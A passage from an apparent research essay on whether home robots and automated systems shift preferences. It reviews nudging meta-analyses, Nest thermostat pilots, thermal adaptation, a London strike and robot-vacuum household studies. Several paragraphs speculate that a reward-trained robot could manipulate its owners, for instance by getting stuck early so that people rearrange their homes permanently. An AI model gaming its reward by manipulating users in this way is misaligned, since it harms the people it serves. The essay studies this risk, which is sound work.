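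Walking 181 centimetres takes little effort. Garnett and colleagues suggest that distance might act partly through effort and partly through visibility, because a diner standing at the first dish may not notice the second. In a kitchen, too, a teapot in a high cupboard is both harder to reach and out of sight, but the teapot model's access cost covers only the reaching. A robot could therefore change what people choose by putting something behind a cereal box on the same shelf, with hardly any change in access cost.

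The food a kitchen contains may matter more than where it is placed. An earlier study by Garnett, Balmford and colleagues (2019), *Impact of increasing vegetarian availability on meal selection and sales in cafeterias*, found that doubling the proportion of vegetarian options raised vegetarian sales by 41% to 79%. Changing the order of the options, at the longer distance, produced relative increases of 25% and 40%. On these figures, a robot that does the shopping could influence a household's meals more than one that only puts the shopping away.

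### The dispute over average effects

Placement trials are part of a larger body of research on choice architecture, or nudging, which means changing how options are presented without forbidding any or significantly changing their cost. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies of nudging, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations and concluded that nudging works in a wide range of settings.

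Researchers and journals prefer to publish trials that find an effect. If ten canteens move fruit to the front and only the three with the best results publish them, the average of the published trials will overestimate the effect, even if every canteen measured accurately. Mertens and colleagues noticed signs of this bias and called it moderate.

Three groups of critics replied that July. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the average effect for missing studies and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, showed that the distribution of published effects looks cut off at the low end, as it would if trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used the same data to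 reach the conclusion stated in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

These corrections apply to an average across reminders, labels, defaults and many other interventions, some of which could work even if the average is close to zero. Changing how much effort something takes looks relatively promising. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the average effect of making something more accessible at 0.43, coincidentally the same as the overall average from Mertens and colleagues. The estimate for making something inconvenient, which is closer to what the shelf does to tea, is 0.67. But these estimates rest on seven and five results respectively, and the confidence interval for inconvenience runs from 0.14 to 1.19.

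*A Meta-Analysis Assessing the Effectiveness of Demand-Side Interventions for Sustainable Food Consumption* (2026), by Paul Lohmann and colleagues, is the largest recent analysis of food choices, and it supports a middle position. It combines 306 effects from 110 articles and more than 2.4 million observations. It covers attempts to make diets more sustainable and to reduce food waste, and counts only what people did, not what they said they would do. The effects were small on average, and most types of intervention looked weaker after correction for severe publication bias, but the effects of availability and defaults held up.

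In *Small on average*, Lohmann told Busch (2026) that the average effect was about 0.3 and that much of the variation between studies remained unexplained. Interventions tended to do better in schools and universities than in grocery shops. He attributed the success of defaults to the effort they save, since people get the default by doing nothing.

A robot that moves a teapot changes how much effort it takes to make tea, but leaves the choice open until someone makes a drink. A robot that has coffee ready at seven every morning makes coffee the default. The evidence for an effect is stronger for defaults than for changes in effort, so a robot that prepares things might deserve more attention than one that only tidies.

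### What remains after the objects go back

Researchers seldom keep measuring after a trial ends, though stair use is one of the better-studied cases. In 88 studies, researchers used choice architecture to get adults to move more or sit less, most often with signs encouraging them to take the stairs. Only 34 of these studies measured anything after researchers removed the intervention. While it was in place, 68% of the studies that measured behaviour found a clear effect. Afterwards, 16 of the 34 found one, 13 found none and five had mixed results. The last measurement was typically four weeks after the intervention ended, and none was later than three months.

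The interventions with lasting effects had run for 7.3 weeks on average, and those without for 3.7 weeks. That fits the idea that people need time to form a habit, though the studies differed in many other ways. A sign by a lift is also quite unlike a high shelf, because it reminds people of something they already believe rather than changing the effort involved.

*Nudging to reduce meat consumption* (Kurz, 2017) came closer to testing whether an effect lasts after the original layout is restored. A university restaurant in Gothenburg moved its vegetarian dish to a spot where customers could see it and changed the dish's place on the menu, while a second restaurant changed nothing and served as a control. The trial lasted three months (University of Gothenburg, *Nudging makes us eat more vegetarian food*). The share of vegetarian lunches rose by about 6 percentage points, and after the restaurant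 returned to its original arrangement, the share was still 4 points higher than before the trial.

Kurz's study is the best evidence here that moving things can have a lasting effect, but it had only one treated restaurant. It also used total sales, so part of the remaining 4 points could be due to changes in who ate there. *Nudging à la carte* supports the immediate effect with a cleaner design, in which customers at a public restaurant randomly received one of two menus that differed in how convenient it was to order meat. It doesn't test whether the effect lasts.

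*Tastes Better than Expected* (Klatt and Schulze-Tilling, 2024) reports an experiment in Bonn in which one university canteen served no meat for a month while two others carried on as usual. In the two months after meat returned, meat's share of main dishes sold at the treated canteen was 7% to 12% lower than before the experiment. Payment cards also let the researchers follow individual guests across the canteens, and those who had usually eaten at the treated canteen were only 4% less likely to choose meat than before. Someone with only the sales figures would have overestimated how much these guests had changed.

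Klatt and Schulze-Tilling also asked guests why they were eating less meat. The most common answer was that they had discovered they liked vegetarian dishes they hadn't tried before. Others thought the vegetarian food had improved, although the menu was the same as before the trial, and some said eating vegetarian had become more of a habit. The surveys showed little sign that guests had changed their ideas of what others ate or approved of.

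This may be new knowledge rather than a new taste, as with the people who became more willing to talk to an AI after trying it. The tea drinker already knows what coffee tastes like, so a month of coffee would teach her much less. The Bonn canteen also removed meat completely, a more drastic change than putting it on a higher shelf. If learning explains most of the lasting effect, placement should have its longest-lasting effects on things people have never tried, such as a spice that a robot moves from the back of the cupboard to the front.

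### How repeated choice could become liking

Psychologists have studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, including a coffee maker and a toaster, and then let each of them choose one of two items to take home. When they rated the goods again, they typically rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The change was larger when their first ratings of the two items had been close. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of giving up something attractive, which people reduce by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

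The standard measure in these free-choice experiments is the spread, which adds the chosen item's gain to the rejected item's loss:

$$\text{spread} = (r_2^{\text{chosen}} - r_1^{\text{chosen}}) - (r_2^{\text{rejected}} - r_1^{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ratings before and after the choice. For about fifty years, most researchers took a positive spread as proof that choosing had changed people's preferences. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the design produces a positive spread even if preferences never change.

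Their argument starts from the fact that ratings measure liking imperfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's liking is always 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but she happens to rate both at 5 on the first day. Because the ratings tie, the experimenter asks her to choose between the two. She picks the toaster 80% of the time because she likes it more, and her second ratings average 6 for the toaster and 4 for the lamp.

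When she picks the toaster, the spread is 2, because the toaster has gained a point and the lamp has lost one. When she picks the lamp, the spread is −2. She picks the toaster 80% of the time, so the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The average is positive even though nothing about her has changed, because her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings didn't capture.

Chen and Risen also showed this with real people, who rated everything twice before choosing. The spread was still positive, even though the choice came too late to affect either rating. In the invented example, the spread would again be 1.2.

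Researchers have since used this order of events as a control. One group chooses between the two ratings, another chooses after both, and researchers count only the difference between the groups' spreads as an effect of choice. Another solution is to make sure that the choice can't reveal existing preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations after telling them that the names would flash up too fast to read. The screen actually showed nonsense, and the experimenters decided which destination each person had "chosen". People still rated that destination higher afterwards, but not if they believed a computer had made the choice. In a later experiment by Sharot's team, in which people could see the options, the change was still there two and a half to three years later.

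A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman of the experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's problem found that choosing changes preferences by a small to moderate amount. So the mechanism Ariely and Norton described seems to be real, but much of the older evidence overstated the effect.

The condition with the computer is the most relevant to the tea drinker. If she feels that the robot has decided she will have coffee, drinking it may do little to change her preferences. If she picks the coffee herself without thinking about the shelf, the choice feels like her own, and she could come to like coffee more. An unobtrusive change of layout might therefore change her tastes more than a robot that openly refused to make tea. No one has tested this with real furniture, and in the free-choice experiments people typically made a single choice between two options they liked about equally.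 At home, people make the same choice hundreds of times, often between things they like to very different degrees.

Chen and Risen's objection also applies to robots. If a robot estimates someone's tastes from a few noisy choices, moves an object and then estimates those tastes again, the estimate could change only because it has become more accurate, even if the tastes stayed the same. Any test of whether a robot has changed someone's preferences therefore needs a comparison in which the estimates improve by the same amount but the robot has no influence.

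Liking can also grow without any choice. In 1968, Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, characters that looked Chinese and photographs of faces, some many times and others rarely or never. People tended to prefer whatever they had seen more often, which he called the mere exposure effect. Coffee pods kept on the counter get more of this exposure than a teapot kept in a closed cupboard. But Zajonc's materials were new to the people who saw them, so the effect is probably weaker for something as familiar as coffee.

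### A fixed change and an adaptive one

In the placement trials, researchers decided in advance what to move, moved it in the same way for everyone, and reported the average result. A learning robot could instead try different positions and keep the ones that raised its reward in one home. Suppose a kitchen has 100 objects, and moving an object changes how often people use it by 30 percentage points for ten of them and makes no difference for the other 90. A trial that moved all 100 would report an average effect of 3 points, while a robot that found the right ten would change the use of each by 30 points.

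These numbers are invented, but the unexplained variation in the trials makes something like this plausible. The reversed result at the Cambridge college would also be less of a problem for a robot than for a caterer, because a robot that learns from results can move a dish back if sales change in the wrong direction. Finding the right objects in a single home would still be slow, for the same reasons as in the teapot model.

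People at home can also undo a robot's changes, for example by carrying the teapot back to the kettle, whereas students can't rearrange a canteen counter. We can't learn from the canteen trials how often people would bother, or what a robot would learn from the mornings when they didn't. The trials measured sales and amounts eaten, mostly over hours or weeks. None of them offered people the same options in a neutral setting months later to test whether their preferences had changed.

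## Field evidence on changed schedules and routines

Unlike canteen customers, who can't move the vegetarian dish, people at home can turn the heating back up. Google's Nest thermostats have an optional feature called Seasonal Savings, which lowers the temperatures in a home's heating schedule by a fraction of a degree a day and adjusts to how people respond. Of the household systems in wide use, it comes closest to a robot that changes a routine in small steps and learns from corrections. Google has offered it to all Nest customers since the summer of 2020, and millions opt in each season, according to Google Nest (2024).

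### How Seasonal Savings changes a schedule

A heating schedule lists set points, the temperatures that the thermostat tries to maintain at different hours. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes changes to the schedule that typically total about 2°F (1°C). On older models, the winter version of Seasonal Savings first lowers the temperature at night, when most people are asleep, and then during hours when the home is regularly empty. Finally, it makes smaller changes to the hours when people are at home and awake.

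The newest model bases its changes on the household's temperature adjustments over the past few months. It lowers a set point and waits until the home has spent time at the new temperature. If mild weather keeps the heating off for two days, the thermostat waits two extra days. Then it either lowers the set point again or, if it detects discomfort, returns to a temperature that was comfortable.

The only sign of discomfort that Google mentions is someone changing the temperature. If nobody does, the system can take another step. A robot that leaves a mug on shelf B because nobody moved it also treats a lack of correction as acceptance.

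Unlike the robots in the formal models, Seasonal Savings makes changes in a direction its designers fixed in advance, towards using less energy. Google doesn't describe any training that rewards the program for approval or a lack of complaints.

Selecting "Enable" once, on the thermostat or in the app, starts the programme on every eligible thermostat in the home. An icon shows when the feature is running, and the app shows which temperatures it has changed. People can turn the dial, edit the schedule or leave the programme. If they do nothing, the new schedule stays in place after the programme ends.

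That is much more open than a robot that rearranges a kitchen overnight. But one person's consent covers everyone in the home. In an Oregon pilot, about a fifth of survey respondents whose thermostats had joined didn't remember enabling the feature. The evaluators suggested that some had forgotten and that in other homes a partner or housemate had enabled it.

### How far set points fell, and whether they stayed down

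The most careful public evaluation is Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017). Energy Trust, a non-profit that funds energy-saving programmes, paid Nest for each customer who joined and hired two outside firms to check the results. For the winter of 2016–17, Nest randomly assigned thermostats to a group that could receive the offer or to a control group. The final data covered 9,144 thermostats in the offer group and 6,024 in the control group.

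People who accept such an offer may differ from those who refuse, so the analysis compared the two whole groups, including the refusals, and then scaled up the difference:

$$\text{effect per participant} = \frac{\text{average in offer group} - \text{average in control group}}{\text{share of offer group that joined}}$$

Set points in the offer group fell by 0.52°F relative to the control group. About 74% of the offer group had joined, which gives a fall of about 0.7°F per participant. Nest calculated these figures from its own thermostats' records. The outside evaluators reviewed the analysis and found no errors. They also reran Nest's separate analysis of how long the heating was on and got almost the same saving, 4.69% compared with Nest's 4.75%.

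The set points then stayed down, with a gap of around 0.6°F between the groups from early January to the end of May. Nobody had yet measured what happened the following winter.

Results differed in an earlier deployment in Massachusetts, according to Nest's own report, which is attached to the *Southern California Gas Company Winter Seasonal Savings Pilot Plan* (2016). In January 2015, Nest targeted 37,586 thermostats, and 54% of them completed the programme. Scheduled set points fell by 1.3°F in about three weeks. Eight weeks later, the drop relative to a comparison group in neighbouring states had shrunk by about half, from 1.35°F to 0.67°F.

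The average combines some customers who had apparently gone back to something close to their old schedules with many others who had kept the new one. Most of the reversal happened within a few weeks, and then set points levelled off. Massachusetts had record snowfall that winter, and Nest suggested that people who were stuck at home had turned the heating up. That's plausible, but the comparison group wasn't randomly assigned, and Nest had an interest in blaming something temporary.

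Two other sets of figures come from Nest Labs. Its *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a trial with the company's own volunteer testers, and a later SoCalGas filing gives Nest's results for the Southern California pilot.

| Deployment | Participation | Average fall in set point | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest's testers, 2013 | 368 of 454 qualifying thermostats completed it | 1.5°F | Nest |
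| Massachusetts, 2015 | 54% of targeted thermostats completed it | 1.3°F, about half of it gone after eight weeks | Nest |
| Oregon, winter 2016–17 | 73% of the offer group joined | 0.7°F, with no decline by the end of May | Nest, checked by outside evaluators |
| Southern California, 2017 | 51% of the target group took part | 0.6°F | Nest |

The falls aren't strictly comparable because the Massachusetts figure is for the scheduled temperature, while the Oregon figure is for the temperature the thermostat was actually set to, including manual changes. By the schedule alone, the fall in Oregon was 0.83°F, and Nest noticed that this gap narrowed a little over the winter.

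### How often people reversed the changes

The Oregon evaluators emailed a survey to participants after the winter, and 245 people, about 5%, answered. Of the 194 who remembered joining, 57% said they had overridden some of the temperature changes and 1% said they had overridden all of them. A third found their homes less comfortable with Seasonal Savings, and 8% found them more comfortable.

Yet Nest told the evaluators that fewer than 5% of participants had dropped out, which included anyone who manually restored the old schedule. People seem to have turned the heating up on particular evenings without undoing the programme. (Those who answered the survey may also have been unusually interested in their thermostats.)

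In the 2013 trial, 106 of the 368 users who finished had changed the temperature while the feature was adjusting it. Their scheduled temperatures fell by an average of 0.97°F, compared with 1.74°F for users who didn't override the feature. Nest estimated that the average reduction would have been about 2°F without any overrides, so the overrides cut it by a quarter.

The programme's operator loses energy savings with each override. The Oregon evaluators recommended gentler temperature changes and more prominent advertising of the savings, the latter partly so that fewer people would adjust their thermostats. Both measures could reduce overrides, but only the first makes the house warmer. A system that learned only from the number of overrides couldn't identify which measure had reduced them.

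### What an unreversed change means

The simplest explanation for why many people in Oregon didn't reverse the changes is that they didn't notice them. Of the 194 respondents, 88 had noticed no change in temperature. About 80 had left the thermostat alone, and 58 of them, or roughly seven in ten, were among those who hadn't noticed a change. The true share may be higher, because the evaluators didn't ask these questions of people who had forgotten joining. Seasonal Savings also makes its largest cuts at night. Someone asleep under a duvet hasn't really accepted a colder bedroom, though she may be no worse off.

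An indifferent person, by contrast, notices the change and doesn't mind. The evaluators' percentages imply that about 25 of the 194 respondents noticed a temperature change but found their homes just as comfortable as before.

Effort could explain why many people overrode a temperature but few restored the schedule. Turning a dial takes a second and fixes the temperature for the night. Editing a week of set points takes several minutes and requires remembering the old ones. The tea drinker faces a similar choice between fetching the teapot each morning and working out how to change the robot's instructions.

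People may also dislike the cold and accept it anyway. In Oregon, 81% of winter respondents said they had joined partly to lower their bills, and 75% were satisfied with the feature, although a third were less comfortable. Someone who puts on a jumper to save money has found that the savings are worth some discomfort to her, but she hasn't come to prefer a colder room.

The remaining possibility is that people got used to the lower temperature and came to find it comfortable. The Oregon set points can't show whether this happened, because the new schedule stayed in place all winter.

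A restored-layout test would be easy to run here. Nest could restore the old schedule in some randomly chosen homes, with the residents' consent, and see whether people turned the heating down. People who had come to prefer cooler rooms would have a reason to do so. Those who pay little attention to the heating would probably ignore this change, as they had ignored the first one.

Evaluators sometimes take customers' silence as a sign of comfort when they have no better evidence. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Evaluation Report* evaluated a rival service without collecting customer feedback. It estimated customers' comfort from the earlier Seasonal Savings surveys and from how often people opted out.

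### Comfort can follow past temperature

People do adapt to the temperatures they live with. Richard de Dear and Gail Brager showed this in 1998 with about 21,000 sets of observations from 160 office buildings. In buildings that people cooled by opening windows, the temperature they found comfortable rose with the temperature outside. The American comfort standard, ASHRAE 55, uses a formula based on their data:

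$$T_{\text{comfort}} = 17.8 + 0.31\,T_{\text{outdoor}}$$

Both temperatures are in degrees Celsius, and the outdoor one is an average over recent days or weeks. When the weather is 10°C warmer, people are comfortable in rooms about 3°C warmer. Lighter clothing and open windows explain part of this. De Dear and Brager argued that expectation explains much of the rest, because people in centrally air-conditioned offices were used to a steady temperature and wanted it to stay steady.

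Indoor experience is easier to separate from climate in China. Since the 1950s, the government has provided winter heating to cities north of a line that roughly follows the Huai River and the Qinling mountains. South of the line, many homes have little heating, though winters can be cold. A northerner may therefore be used to warmer rooms in January than someone from Shanghai, even though the north has colder weather.

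Maohui Luo and colleagues (not the Luo who studied bedtime videos) used this division in *The Dynamics of Thermal Comfort Expectations* (2016) to compare people who had stayed in one region with people who had moved between the two. Those who moved from unheated buildings to heated ones soon came to expect warmth, while those who moved the other way took much longer to accept cool rooms. Their later study, *Indoor Climate Experience, Migration, and Thermal Comfort Expectation in Buildings* (2018), again linked what people expected of a building to the indoor climates they had known.

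People choose whether to move, so migrants may differ from those who stay, and they also change jobs, clothes and housing when they arrive. Even so, the evidence from migrants comes closer to showing a change of preference than most of the evidence from canteens. The same room at the same temperature feels acceptable to one person and too cold to another, partly because of the rooms they lived in before.

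The speed of adaptation matters for a system that relies on corrections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman turns the heating up whenever a room is at least 1°F colder than she expects. Each day, her expectation moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the actual temperature. If the thermostat lowers the set point by 0.1°F a day, the gap between what she expects and what she gets on day $n$ is

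$$g_n = 0.1 \times \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

If she adapts quickly, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap is still only 0.88°F on day 20, and she never touches the dial even though the room is now 2°F colder. If the temperature had dropped by 2°F all at once, she would have turned the heating up on the first day. If she adapts slowly, with $\alpha = 0.02$, the gap passes 1°F on day 12 and she turns the heating up.

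Whether she objects to a given final schedule can therefore depend on how fast it is introduced and how fast she adapts. If people in Oregon adjusted to cooler rooms as slowly as the Chinese migrants did, the change probably came too fast for them, which would fit with all the overrides.

The asymmetry Luo and colleagues found suggests that a system could shift people's sense of comfort more easily toward more heating than toward less. If a thermostat were rewarded for approval, people might welcome an extra degree, soon expect it and object when it was taken away. The reward would then favor small increases and discourage reversing them. Something similar could happen with a robot that does more and more of the tidying, though nobody has tested whether people adapt to help in the home as they adapt to heat.

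### A strike that taught commuters better routes

A change of routine can also last because people learn something from it. In February 2014, a two-day strike on the London Underground closed more than half the network's stations. Many commuters had to find another way to work, while others could travel as usual.

Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems (2017) used the strike as a natural experiment in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*. They obtained anonymous travel-card records for 20 working days around the strike, which showed where and when each passenger entered and left the network, and used them to identify regular commuters and their usual journeys. They then compared commuters whose journeys the strike had disrupted with the other commuters, both before and after the strike, to account for people who change their route in any ordinary week.

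After two days of disruption, about one in twenty of the affected commuters kept a new route once the stations had reopened. This was in effect a restored-layout test on a whole city's commute.

Larcom, Rauch and Willems argued that these commuters hadn't known their best route. The Underground map distorts distances for clarity, in some areas more than others. Lasting changes were more common among commuters from areas where the map was more misleading, as we'd expect if people had chosen their old routes on poor information. Commuters whose usual lines were slow also had more to learn from trying other routes, since the map doesn't show how fast trains run.

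Surprisingly, people who made the same journey hundreds of times a year hadn't already found the faster route. Looking up an alternative takes little effort, and the researchers concluded that this effort was unlikely to be the reason. They argued instead that people experiment too little when their usual routine works well enough.

They also estimated that the time saved by those who switched would eventually exceed the time that all commuters lost during the strike. That estimate depends on commuters keeping their new routes far beyond the 20 days of data. It also adds up gains and losses across different people, and the strike was mostly a nuisance for the nineteen in twenty who didn't switch.

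The commuters who switched had probably learned something new without changing what they wanted, which was a quick and tolerable journey. The Bonn canteen guests who discovered vegetarian dishes they liked were similar. A positive result in a restored-layout test therefore doesn't prove that anyone's preferences have changed, and a preference-shift penalty that treated these commuters as manipulated would be mistaken.

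A home robot could have the same effect by accident. Suppose its evening vacuuming drives the violinist out of the living room at seven, so she tries practising before breakfast and finds that she concentrates better. She might keep the new hour even if the robot changed its schedule. To help tell whether she kept it because of what she learned, rather than out of habit or resignation, researchers could ask her what she had learned. They could also tell other violinists about morning practice, without disrupting their evenings, and see whether they switch too.

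However, the strike gives little support for letting robots disrupt people for their own good. Nobody chose which stations to close in order to make commuters behave in a particular way. A robot that keeps whichever disruptions raise its reward may not keep the ones that teach people something useful.

### How long habits take to form

The two-day strike was almost certainly too short to create a habit, which is another reason to attribute the change to learning. The best-known study of how long habits take to form is *How Are Habits Formed* by Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010). They asked 96 volunteers to choose a healthy behaviour, such as eating fruit with lunch, and do it once a day in the same situation for 12 weeks. Each day, the volunteers reported how automatic it felt.

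For many of them, automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following the curve

$$H(t) = H_{\max} - (H_{\max} - H_0)\,e^{-kt}$$

where $H_0$ is the strength of the habit at the start, $H_{\max}$ the level at which it settles and $k$ the speed of learning. Among the 39 people whose reports fitted the curve well, the median time to reach 95% of the final level was 66 days. The range was 18 to 254 days, and since the study lasted only 84, the longest times are extrapolations. Missing a single day made little difference.

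On this curve, a habit that starts from nothing and takes 66 days to form would reach about 9% of its full strength after two days, 61% after three weeks and 74% after a month. For someone at the slow end of the range, it would reach only 30% after a month. So a month of coffee could leave one tea drinker with a fairly firm habit and another with a weak one.

Later work supports a wide range of habit-formation times more than any single number. In *Time to Form a Habit* (2024), Ben Singh and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Median times were typically 59 to 66 days, but means were 106 to 154 days because some people took much longer, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues used records of behaviour instead of self-reports in *What Can Machine Learning Teach Us about Habit Formation?* (2023), and found that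 going to the gym typically took months to become habitual, while handwashing among hospital staff took weeks.

The habit of making a hot drink probably forms at a pace closer to handwashing than to going to the gym, because making a drink is quick, frequent and tied to one place. But unlike Lally's volunteers, who wanted their new habits, the tea drinker didn't ask for hers, and no study has measured how long habits take to form when a machine's rearrangement produces them.

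These times apply only to things people do themselves. When a thermostat lowers a set point, the residents don't repeat any action, so they form no habit, and a colder schedule can last for months without changing them. Making the drink in the kitchen each morning is a repeated action, so it can become a habit. If a manufacturer moved things around for two weeks, put them back and found that people's old choices returned, the result would show very little about the effect of keeping the same layout for three months.

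## Observations of homes that adapted to robot vacuums

Early robot vacuums couldn't lift chairs out of their way, so people who wanted them to work had to alter their homes. Researchers have studied these changes for about twenty years, in small studies that rely mostly on interviews and diaries.

Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University ran one of the first studies, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. According to NSF's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, she gave six families in Pennsylvania either a Roomba robot vacuum or a handheld stick vacuum with similar cleaning capacity and followed them for a year. For *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) gave a Roomba to each of 30 households around Atlanta and made 149 visits in all, following each home for about six months. For *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues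 (2013) used a similar design with nine households in Switzerland and asked them to keep cleaning diaries.

### What people changed

Sung and colleagues divided the process into four stages. In pre-adoption, people form expectations of the robot. In adoption, they form first impressions. In adaptation, which lasts about a month, they learn what the robot can't do and make changes to accommodate it. In use and retention, running the robot becomes routine. Before the robot arrived, people drew a plan of their home and marked where they expected to use the robot. Every household marked the entire indoor area. Six months later, one household that had marked all three floors ran the robot only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen.

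Most of the rearranging happened during adaptation. Robots broke a full-sized mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Owners started folding up rugs, clearing clutter and blocking the robot's path with everyday objects before each run. Some made more permanent changes, such as putting a book under a lamp so the robot wouldn't get stuck climbing it, or cutting the tassels off a rug. By the sixth month, folding the rugs and putting wires away had become a habit.

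In Switzerland, one family bought covers for the cables of its television and games console. A man who lived alone lifted his coffee table onto the sofa and put the chairs away before each run, and was still doing so after six months.

*Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components* (Zengin, 2026) reports the most drastic changes, based on interviews with 16 people in Turkey during the pandemic. One had paid a carpenter to change the legs of a bed so that the robot could clean underneath, and another had raised a bed on stacks of wooden coasters. Others had replaced carpets or glued their fringes out of sight. One household broke up the raised threshold of its bathroom and later learned that it could have bought a ramp instead.

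Some of the Turkish users also planned purchases around the robot. One ruled out fringed carpets when shopping for the bathroom. Another said she would never buy dark carpets, because the robot spun on the spot when it reached the navy ones in her kitchen.

For now, she kept her navy carpets, shut the kitchen door and cleaned the room herself. A 71-year-old woman in Switzerland also kept her Persian carpets and used the robot only in the kitchen. So people sometimes had the robot clean less of the home instead of changing the home to suit it.

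Homes can also become easier for robots to navigate for reasons unrelated to robots. Tokunaga (2023), in *Robot Vacuum Cleaners as Everyday Objects*, studied how the machines became ordinary in Japan, where step-free floors built for accessibility also contributed. Counting thresholds in homes before and after robots became common would therefore overstate how much the robots changed homes.

### Who did the work and who gave up

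The studies differ on whether a robot changes who cleans. In the families Forlizzi studied, more men and children got involved in cleaning, often in pairs, and a 13-year-old girl gradually took over the Roomba and moved it into her bedroom. In three of the Atlanta homes, children aged 9 to 12 became the main users and also emptied the bin and changed the filters.

The Swiss diaries show a smaller change in who vacuumed. Women and girls, including paid cleaners, did 75% of the ordinary vacuuming and 67% of the Roomba runs, while men did 14% and 23%. At first, children put crumbs in front of the robot and held up carpets for it, but they soon lost interest. Fink and colleagues concluded that the robot didn't profoundly change cleaning roles. They also noticed that people who lived alone found it easier to adjust their homes, because people who share a home have to agree on changes such as putting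 the carpet away.

Robot vacuums still left people with work to do. In *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, Vrain, Bieser and Wilson followed ten homes around Oxford for a month without a robot and a month with one. The time people spent cleaning floors fell by 45%, or about 24 minutes a week. But the participants' diaries didn't count the tidying beforehand, and one participant felt that, with tidying included, she spent as long as ever. Another spent more than two hours in one week supervising the robot and staying nearby to untangle rugs from its rollers.

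Some households stopped using their robots. One man in Atlanta had said in advance that he wouldn't use a robot if he had to clear the floor for it, and he stopped after a few tries for that reason. Another household liked the cleaning but gave up after five months of technical failures. In Switzerland, three of the nine households made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally, and the two with the highest initial expectations rejected it. Fink and colleagues count the 71-year-old as an occasional user, but also report that she had stopped using it completely after about three months.

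Zengin's interviews contain no such cases because she recruited only people with at least six months' experience. Her sample therefore probably overstates how much a typical buyer would adapt their home.

### How a home comes to suit a machine

A robot vacuum does one job under narrow conditions, and its failures are easy to notice because it gets stuck under the bed or sends a notification to someone's phone. The owner can't rewrite its software but can move whatever got in the way. Once the robot succeeds, the owner has a reason to leave the room that way.

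Whether a permanent change to the home is worthwhile depends on how often the robot runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting the robot over a bathroom threshold takes a minute per run and removing the threshold takes three hours. Someone who runs the robot daily gets the time back in six months, while someone who runs it once a week needs about three and a half years. Removing the threshold also makes each run easier, so an owner acting only for their own convenience may run the robot more often and then have more reason to remove the next obstacle.

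Forlizzi's comparison fits this explanation. The stick vacuum changed nobody's routine, although it cleaned about as well as the Roomba. She attributed the difference to the robot's autonomy and apparent intelligence. A simpler reason might be that a person pushing a vacuum can steer around the toys or kick them aside, so they don't need to clear the floor first. Both explanations could be true, and six families are too few to decide between them. The 71-year-old with the Persian carpets moved stacks of magazines that had stood in her living room for over two years because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them.

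The robots in these studies did not plan these changes. They had no model of their owners and no reward that increased when somebody sawed off a bed leg. Homes changed to suit what the robots could do even though the robots had no incentive to change them, so a household's adaptation to its robot is not evidence that the robot manipulated the household. A humanoid such as NEO could pick up the toys itself, but its failures at other tasks might lead people to make different changes.

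A learning robot would also benefit when owners adapted their homes. If its reward counted completed runs, its score would rise after the carpenter's visit, and a company comparing two versions of its software could credit the newer one for gains that came from the owners' work. A policy trained on total reward over many months might gain by getting stuck often in the first weeks, if that led people to clear the way permanently. This would resemble the robot in the teapot model, which accepts early complaints to get later approval. The household studies give no evidence that any robot vacuum has learned such a strategy.

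### Whether people came to want different homes

A mother in Atlanta provides some of the best evidence that standards rose. She said the robot motivated her to do a major clean of the whole house, because the floors were now clean and clutter-free and she wanted the rest to match. An Oxford participant similarly said the cleaner floors made her stairs look dirtier, so she cleaned skirting boards and dusty corners while the robot ran. Her household also stopped leaving clothes on the floor and fixed its bedside tables to the walls.

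The idea has a precedent in the history of housework. Vrain and colleagues cite the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that washing machines led people to expect cleaner clothes and wash them more often. Nicholls and Strengers (2019) linked robot vacuums to rising standards of cleanliness in Australian homes in *Robotic vacuum cleaners save energy?*

But much of the behaviour is also what we'd expect from people whose wants stayed the same. Some of Forlizzi's families decided that a machine that could clean under the furniture was worth the effort of keeping clutter off the floor. Tidying now got them a vacuumed floor as well as a tidy one, so they could reasonably do more of it without valuing a clear floor any more than before.

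One of Zengin's participants still liked small rugs as decoration but preferred to get rid of things that slowed the robot down, because she was short of time. The robot had made rugs less convenient to keep without changing her taste for them. Another participant knew which furniture would suit the robot but refused to change her decor for it.

In other homes, the robot prompted people to do things they already wanted to do. The mother who bought the cable covers said the cables had annoyed her for a long time. The woman with the magazines had been meaning to tidy them, and afterwards she was happy to have more space. She may also have learned that she liked the room better that way, like the London commuters who found a better route during the strike.

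Novelty explains part of the early enthusiasm. During the Oxford trial, households cleaned their floors 32% more often than before, counting the robot's runs, and for almost three times as long in total. More than a year later, the total time was still 44% above the original level, but the frequency was 4% below it. One participant said they made more effort during the trial to find out how good the robot was. In Switzerland, people's average rating of the robot's impact on their household fell from 4.2 out of seven after the first use to 2.8 after six months.

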